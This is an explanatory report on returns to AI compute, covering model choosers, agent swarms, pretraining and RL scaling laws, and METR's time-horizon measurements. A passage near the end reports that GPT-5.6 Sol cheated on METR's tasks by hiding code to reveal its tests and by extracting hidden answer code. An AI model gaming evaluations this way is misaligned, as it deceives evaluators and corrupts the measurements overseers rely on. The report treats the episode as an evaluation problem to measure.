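Another way to use existing models better is to use several of them. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on every question in 16 benchmarks and calculated how well a perfect chooser among the models would do. Most of the team works at Martian, a company that sells software for choosing among models.

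Their chooser comes in two versions. The first picks a model without access to any answers, using each model's true chance of success on each question. On average across the benchmarks, it makes 54% fewer errors than the best single model. The second has access to all the answers, ten from each model, and always picks a correct one if there is one. It makes 82% fewer errors than the best single model.

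Both percentages are averages of the error reductions on each benchmark, which gives nearly solved benchmarks a lot of weight. On one set of simple Python exercises, the chooser that picks in advance raises accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5%, an 80% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests jobs on a computer's command line, it raises accuracy from 40.8% to 49.0%, a 14% reduction. Averaging the accuracies first gives a rise from 82.4% to 88.8%, or 36% fewer errors. Choosing with every answer in view raises the average accuracy to 95.2%, or 73% fewer errors.

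Fowler and colleagues correct for a bias that earlier studies ignored. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and each tries it ten times, the luckiest model will be right about 79% of the time on average. Anyone who mistakes that score for the model's real ability will report a gain that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the team estimates what the result would be with unlimited runs.

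No correction can supply a perfect chooser, because a real one has to guess which model suits a question and will sometimes guess wrong. The version that sees every answer must also recognize the right one, at no cost. Results on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, show how generous that assumption is. With one answer from each of the 21 models, this chooser scores 100%, but if all 21 had guessed at random, at least one would still have picked the correct option 99.8% of the time.

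A checker that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on what repeated attempts can achieve. Say a model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the user keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that it is right is

P(right) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a model is right 5% of the time and a checker passes one wrong answer in a hundred, 84% of the answers that pass will be right. If the checker passes one wrong answer in ten, only 34% will be. More attempts make it likelier that some answer will pass, but not that a passing answer is right. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, and the true ones will often be lower. The AI graders in NVIDIA's olympiad entry, for example, gave overly high scores on exactly the two problems the system failed to solve.

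Ten answers from every model cost about $9.34 per question on average, 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. Fowler and colleagues point out that their method is the most naive available, and that stopping at the first correct answer would cost less. The approach is practical today for programs with good tests, and the scores suggest that much of the ability already exists. Using it for an analyst's report would first require a judge who can tell a sound report from one that only looks sound, and a model that could do that would already be a better analyst.

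### Running many agents in parallel

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to get its Navier–Stokes result. Ramez Naam, a futurist, argues in a 2026 essay that people are too impressed by such numbers. He accepts that more agents get through many problems faster, but says they do much less to increase the difficulty of the problems a system can solve.

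Naam sorts returns by how quickly they diminish. If output grows as n^b, where n is the number of agents, then doubling output takes 2^(1/b) times as many agents. That is 4 times as many at b = 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, which are worse still, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed number of points. Naam reads the best evidence from larger teams as showing returns that are logarithmic or worse.

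Data from Anthropic fit this fairly well. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, citing the documentation of Claude Opus 5.5, reports that the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and that further agents added much less. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given longer. Noam Brown, who works on agent swarms at OpenAI, has no evidence that the Navier–Stokes run needed 10,000 agents, and thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He attributes the breakthrough mainly to the strength of the unreleased model, and less than a tenth of it to the use of many agents.

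Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates the loss with a formula that economists use for human teams, in which a team of n works n^λ times as fast as one member. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for people. At those values, 100 agents would finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent, but would do 4 to 10 times as much total work.

Forecasts of runaway AI progress often assume much larger speedups than those in Ord's range. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who assume that doubling research effort makes AI software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In Ord's range, doubling the number of agents gets a job done only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

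Two other studies found that a team of agents can be no better than a single agent, or even worse. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two tests of multi-step reasoning. When a single agent had as much compute as the whole team, it almost always did at least as well. The researchers attribute this to information lost each time one agent hands work to another. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, and they helped weaker models more. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Cari aziende, più agenti IA non garantiscono risultati migliori* reports on a Google and MIT comparison of 180 set-ups. Once a single agent succeeded at a task more than 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower the score. Agents that worked without communicating multiplied errors 17-fold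 compared with a single agent, while a central coordinator limited the increase to about fourfold.

These results may not be permanent. The Stanford team used models that developers had trained to work alone. Brown says OpenAI has since begun training models to message each other and pursue goals together, and that this was very hard because messages from other agents used to distract them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that forecasters of research in general need to know both how much effort is available and how fast people or AI systems are getting better at using a great deal of it at once. If agents are learning to cooperate, Ord's λ may rise.

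Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, have found evidence against Naam's view. According to Understanding AI, they reported in September 2026 that teams of agents beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that every agent working alone failed at one task. Teams helped most on long tasks where someone could check progress along the way. These results come from a handful of examples, and nobody knows yet how far they generalise.

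A flat curve can also come from the choice of problems. If attempts are independent and the checker is perfect, the earlier formula for pass@k applies. On a problem that one attempt solves 10% of the time, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time and thirty succeed 96% of the time, so further attempts add little. On a problem that one attempt solves 0.1% of the time, going from ten attempts to a hundred raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%, and a thousand attempts raise it to 63%. Someone who tested only the easier problem would conclude that large numbers of agents are a waste, even though the chance of solving the harder one grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, up to about a hundred attempts.

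Speed can sometimes lead to greater capability as well. If many agents run experiments on how to train AI, they don't become more capable themselves, but the next model may. Brown thinks a threefold speed-up of AI research is possible but doesn't expect a hundredfold one soon. The writer Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, is unsure how much the argument matters while the models keep getting steadily better.

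### Why the same extra time helps some models more

The value of more computation also depends on which model gets it. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or proving formal theorems. The models worked for hours and could submit improved versions, and an automatic check scored each submission.

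For each model and type of task, the team fitted a curve for the odds of the score, meaning the score divided by what is missing from 100%:

odds at time t = odds at the first checkpoint × (t / t₀)^κ

Here t₀ is the time of the first checkpoint, and κ sets how much the model gains from further work. Doubling the time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. If two models both score 20% after two hours, one with κ = 0.2 and the other with κ = 0.5, the formula gives them 26% and 38% after twelve hours. These values are invented, but the team saw the same pattern in formal mathematics, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores that then diverged.

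To find out what determines the starting score and κ, they summarised each model's results on 29 ordinary benchmarks in five numbers, much as the studies of common factors do. The combination of these numbers that predicted a model's starting score differed from the one that predicted its later gains. In systems and software engineering, for example, final scores were most closely related to benchmarks of programming in large codebases, while continued improvement was related to scientific reasoning.

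The predictions were good but not much better than those from simpler methods. Using only the early part of each run, the team predicted the later average scores to within about 2.3 points. Assuming no further improvement gave an error of 3.1 points, and fitting a separate curve to each model without benchmark results gave 2.5. Knowing a model's other abilities therefore reduced the error by about 0.2 points.

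The links to particular benchmarks are even less certain. Zheng and colleagues compared 29 benchmarks, with only four or five models for each type of task. With five models, two unrelated rankings will show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. They present these links as associations and have not yet released some of the runs that others would need to check them. The evidence is stronger that models with similar early scores can gain very different amounts from the same extra hours.

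The share of models still improving on a given task also fell, from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, as average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9. Some models had made their gains early. On tasks that involved optimising computer systems, three models had made at least 91% of their improvement by the time they had used 60% of the budget, compared with 71.5% for GLM 5.2.

The team used the same data to design a rule that stops a run when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost. In tests on past runs, the rule cut running time by about a third, and scores fell by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.

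These results suggest that better use complements a stronger model more than it replaces one. In the Stanford experiment, though, teams helped weaker models more, so strong models don't always gain more. Much depends on how far the task is beyond the weaker model. For example, two models might each get 20 attempts and a perfect checker. If they solve a task 10% and 60% of the time on a single attempt, the weaker model rises to 88% and the stronger one to nearly 100%, so most of the difference disappears. If they solve it 0.01% and 2% of the time, the weaker model reaches 0.2% and the stronger one 33%, so a difference too small to notice on a single attempt becomes large.

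The 2026 olympiad contained both kinds of task, which is why AutoFyn could raise GLM 5.2's score so much without enabling it to solve Problem 3.

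## Returns to training and inference compute

When better use of a model is not enough, as on Problem 3, a developer has to build a stronger one, and most ways of doing that take more compute. Returns to scale are the improvement in performance from a given increase in compute, data or model size. A developer can put extra compute into pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning during use, and the returns differ a good deal among the three.

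### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers track pretraining by its loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier. As training compute C grows, the loss falls roughly along a power law, known as a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

L∞ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

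Returns to compute diminish steeply. Three successive tenfold increases in compute lower a reducible loss of 1.00 to 0.89, 0.79 and then 0.71. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by less. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute (2^20).

Loss is a poor measure of usefulness. Most tokens in a program or a proof are easy to predict, and a few determine whether it works. Suppose one token in a thousand is decisive, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 1% to 50%. The average loss drops by only ln(50)/1000, or about 0.004, yet the model now often succeeds where it almost always failed. Another model might get the same drop by predicting the layout of copyright notices better, which wouldn't help it write working programs or proofs.

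### How small gains compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tiny gains in accuracy can be worth a lot because they compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has t steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The model then completes the task with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes at that rate:

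H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, the results are:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. By the same formula, doubling the task length five times, from one step to 32, requires accuracy to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. The accuracy gains shrink while the task length grows exponentially, so a flattening benchmark curve and METR's steep one can reflect the same progress.

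However, the derivation starts from accuracy, so the return on compute also depends on how much the added compute improves accuracy. When p is close to 1, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the example above, ten times the compute would let the model complete tasks only 12% longer. Compounding therefore justifies heavy spending only if errors on real steps fall much faster than the reducible loss.

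Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task, requiring no planning or outside knowledge, to test how accuracy holds up over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion weights.

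All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even when both found the first step easy. This is good evidence that increasing model size improves reliability as well as knowledge, but the team had at most four sizes from any one family and sensibly declined to fit a scaling law.

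The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn, possibly because the text they had to track grew longer, or because it contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by rewriting each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was a little below its starting level, and the very largest models barely declined. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 dropped, even for the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue error-ridden text with more errors.

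Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3 models that think before each answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history of earlier answers helped ordinary models, but telling them to check their work did not fully fix the problem. Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one turn. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, could do no more than six at 80% accuracy without reasoning. Among models that reasoned, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. A majority vote over several short attempts helped only slightly.

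The experiment has models add up numbers, which a calculator can do, and the team accepts that success at this is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. A real project can be completed in many acceptable ways and offers many chances to undo a mistake, but the experiment's measure of task accuracy gives no credit for corrections.

### Failure rates over a long task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried the constant-failure assumption on more realistic work. He used data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software and research tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. In his model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a person would need. It then has a half-life T, much as a radioactive atom does:

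P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. An agent that finishes ten-hour jobs half the time would reach 99% reliability only on jobs shorter than nine minutes.

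*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about three times. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. To illustrate the second explanation, suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on each task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon about 10 minutes, which is 4.5 times shorter.

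People's results depart from the model even more. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% success at twelve hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at fixing their earlier mistakes, but notes that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

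Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate and has concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao replies that a curve of success against task length can't show this, for the reason in the example above, and proposes a test using repeated runs.

If an agent fails at a constant rate λ during a task of length t, it succeeds once with probability e^(−λt) and twice in a row with probability e^(−2λt), which is also its chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. Because this holds for easy and hard tasks alike, it also holds for the average across tasks, provided long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. The task length at which the agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should therefore be half its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds once half the time. If it is less than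 half, failure rates probably fall during a task, and if it is more than half, they probably rise.

Zhao found no clear evidence of falling failure rates for any model in METR's public data. In the first release, the evidence suggested rising failure rates for five frontier models. In the second, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites a calculation of the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, while a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

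Zhao cautions that the result may instead arise because the time a person needs for a task is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. In either case, an agent tends to solve a given task every time or never. In about 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the usual formulas suggest, and a user whose agent keeps failing at the same task has more reason to want a stronger model.

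### Pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

For years, OpenAI regularly made its models more capable by increasing pretraining compute. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff as saying that each whole version number represented about 100 times more compute. Half a version would then represent about ten times more.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 followed in August, and headlines said that scaling was dead. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

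The pause in scaling had a more ordinary explanation. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 10^27 operations. By You's estimate, OpenAI owned around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and such a run would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. It had also found a way to improve its models with less compute. Before reasoning models, pretraining used about 100 times as much compute as all later training, so developers could multiply the later training many times over while adding little to the total. Epoch AI expected the pause to end once later training was no longer such a small share of compute, though it said a shortage of good data might hinder further scaling.

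In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that help to test this. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the models have not seen in training. Assuming natural logarithms, the right-hand column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token.

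| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The Microsoft figure comes from thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which also describes OpenAI's chart. The loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward, through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased model.

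OpenAI's models improved enormously during the flat stretch, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thezvi concludes that almost all of that improvement came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A developer could evidently raise general capability a lot without a much better base model. The steep stretch shows that pretraining could still produce gains too. OpenAI attributes those gains mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI's help with the research.

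The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represents a larger advance if the floor, which is unknown, is higher. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, the fall is equivalent to using about 37 times more compute if the floor is zero, and about 9,000 times more if it is 0.5. OpenAI says more generally that apparent progress will slow near the floor while each small gain means more.

Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out text, according to thezvi. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer packs the same text into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model will score 0.96 instead of 0.91. If uncorrected, such a change could hide real progress in the flat years. It could not easily explain the later fall, since Microsoft says that its MAI-2 uses OpenAI's current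 tokenizer and scores close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pachocki argues that lowering the loss is the main source of surprising new abilities, and reports that a stream of mathematical results began when it reached about 0.76. The timing is striking, but almost everything about OpenAI's models was improving at once, so the lower loss may not be the cause. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful model. GPT-6.2 Astra's base model predicts text much better than GPT-5.2's, and Astra solves extremely hard problems, but thezvi found that most user feedback was negative, largely because the model is bad at working out what the user wants.

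### Reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), measured the returns to reinforcement learning directly. They found that a power law fitted poorly and used an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

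Suppose a model starts at a 20% success rate, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 hours of chip time, with B equal to 1. Its success rate is then 24% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The last tenfold increase takes 900,000 more hours, ten times as many as the one before it, and adds only about three points. To improve much further, a developer at that stage would need to raise the ceiling, which more of the same training would not do.

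Using a larger model seems to be one of the best ways to get more from reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports experiments that took over 400,000 hours of chip time. A large model matched one with 8 billion weights after a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, then passed it. This supports the idea that pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other, so a developer who neglects the base model gets less from each hour of later training.

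The curves plot success on 1,000 problems held out from the collection the models trained on. They show how quickly a model improves at the kind of task it practises, but they don't measure transfer to other work.

An October 2026 attempt to check the result left the ceiling in some doubt. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both matched the data almost perfectly, because the flattening appears only late in training, beyond what most research teams can afford. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the observed compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

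Doubling compute is a small increase for companies that plan in multiples of ten. In the example above, a straight line through the results at 10,000 and 100,000 hours predicts 61% at 200,000 hours, while the S-curve gives 58%. At a million hours, the line predicts 73%, which is 13 points above the model's ceiling. An outsider with data from the middle of the curve can't tell whether a company is near its ceiling, and the company may not know either.

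Ord reached a more pessimistic view in October 2025, based on the slopes of charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models o1 and o3. On a contest mathematics test, using 100 times more inference compute raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Increasing reinforcement-learning compute by the same factor raised them only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times more. By this estimate, ten times more reinforcement-learning compute improves scores about as much as three times more inference compute.

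Ord then compared these returns with the gain from one GPT generation, which corresponds to about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers, including some at Epoch AI, have estimated that this much extra pretraining improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, the same gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord thinks no company could pay for that once reinforcement learning takes up much of the training budget.

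A plausible reason for such poor returns is that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only that its final answer was wrong. But the figure of a million multiplies several rough conversions, and the slopes come from one company's charts, whose compute axis had no numbers. The figure also assumes a fixed base model. If a better base model cuts the required training to a sixth, as one did for Khatri and colleagues, the returns to reinforcement learning improve with each new generation. Ord's figure is best read as a warning that continuing to improve models through reinforcement learning alone would be expensive.

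### Who pays for longer reasoning

In Ord's comparison, inference compute has better returns than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning taught the first reasoning models to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, but he thinks most of the benefit came from the extra inference compute spent on that reasoning.

He objects to the cost. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. If a company spent $1 billion on training a model and $2 billion a year on running it, ten times as much training would add $9 billion once, while thirty times as much reasoning on every task would add $58 billion a year.

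The objection is weaker because customers can reserve the longest reasoning for tasks that are worth the price, as OpenAI did when it spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. The cost of a given level of performance also tends to fall, as it did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the best available result can become more expensive.

Longer reasoning often gives an employer the ability expected of next year's models now, but at a high price. It helps little when the model reasons well but has misunderstood the request.

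### Whether the recent pace was a one-off

Even if each kind of compute still has decent returns, the recent pace may depend on a change that can happen only once. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years:

| | At the start | Two years later, share at 50% | Two years later, share still 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
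| Total training compute | 100 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 800 | 16 |
| Pretraining and the rest | 99 | 800 | 1,584 |

If a company's training compute grows 16-fold in two years while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning compute grows 800-fold. Over the next two years, that share can at most double. If it stays at 50% and total compute again grows 16-fold, reinforcement learning compute also grows 16-fold. If returns are logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, the company gets 2.9 such increases in the first period and 1.2 in the second. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore falls by almost 60%, even though total compute keeps growing at the same rate.

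In the table, pretraining compute grows only eightfold in two years while reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute. Once the shares settle, pretraining compute again grows 16-fold in two years, which partly remedies the slowdown.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, based a forecast on this argument. METR's time horizons had been doubling every seven months, but had begun to double about every three and a half. The post's best guess was that progress would start to slow in 2026 and return to the old pace in 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute. It treated the gain already made as permanent. After two years, the faster pace produces horizons about ten times as long as the slower pace would.

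Some commenters on the post thought the slowdown had already begun. They pointed out that 80% horizons had jumped when reinforcement learning took off and then returned to roughly their earlier slope, while 50% horizons kept rising rapidly. Measurement noise could explain the difference, and a METR employee has warned that it might be inflating recent 50% estimates.

The early slowdown that the post forecast did not appear in the rest of 2026. The post had used the ECI to check METR's figures, and the ECI trend held, with GPT-6 Astra on the trend line and Claude Fable 5.2 above it. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than it had for years. The arithmetic of the one-off gain could still be correct. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether or when reinforcement learning's share stopped rising. But the argument did not allow for another source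 of gains picking up when this one weakened, as pretraining seems to have done at OpenAI. The part of the forecast about 2027 remains open.

### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods can also substitute for more chips. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which the compute needed to reach the same result has fallen, and they multiply this by physical compute to get "effective compute". If a company doubles its chips and halves the compute it needs for a given result, its effective compute grows fourfold.

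*METR Time Horizons* says effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, and cites an estimate that physical compute has grown three to four times a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an efficiency gain of 2.5 to 3.3 times a year, which compounds to between 16 and 36 times over three years. The post calls it a little suspicious that effective compute, time horizons and AI companies' revenue are all growing tenfold a year.

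On these figures, methods contribute nearly as much as chips. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, also says compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration. He thinks perplexity would be a better basis for limits on AI development than compute alone, because a cap on chips would miss efficiency gains.

A developer can use efficiency gains to reach the same quality for less money rather than to build a stronger model, and OpenAI's flat pretraining record before 2026 may partly reflect that choice. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was far more useful. Cheaper training and reasoning help an employer with a disappointing model only if more training or reasoning can fix the model's remaining faults.

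## Tests on long, open-ended and professional work

A model's remaining faults are easiest to find in work that takes a skilled person hours or days. Tests of such work gave very different results in November 2026. The best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week, yet on a new test of professional assignments the best model completed only 12%. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose tasks and defined success.

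### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task (√(2 × 8) = 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

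An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR chooses a harness on a separate, smaller set of tasks, and sets a limit on tokens and time. An automatic check scores each run, and reviewers go through the ones that look like cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is again the formula from the theory of examinations, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.6 succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon.

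The horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may never have worked for ten hours. A model also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

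The table shows part of the series. The first five rows come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
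| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

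These figures also depend on the tasks. When METR revised its task collection in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a ten-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in some other job.

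### Why the old tasks ran out

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

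Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few failures to show where its ability ended. The upper limit of the interval around its estimated horizon is more than five times the estimate. Lee points out that this made it impossible to tell whether progress had really accelerated that winter. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

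Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the tasks had run out only at a 50% success rate, a low standard, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range of the old tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

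Cheating was a separate problem. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that the answer depended heavily on how it detected and scored runs in which the model broke the rules. In some runs the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had detected a lower rate of cheating in every other public model it had run in the same basic harness. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, which makes such an unflattering finding more credible.)

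A modest amount of cheating can substantially lengthen the measured horizon. If counting the cheating runs as successes lifted the model in the example above from 50% to 60% on ten-hour tasks, and the curve kept its shape, the horizon would rise from ten hours to about sixteen.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the new collection includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

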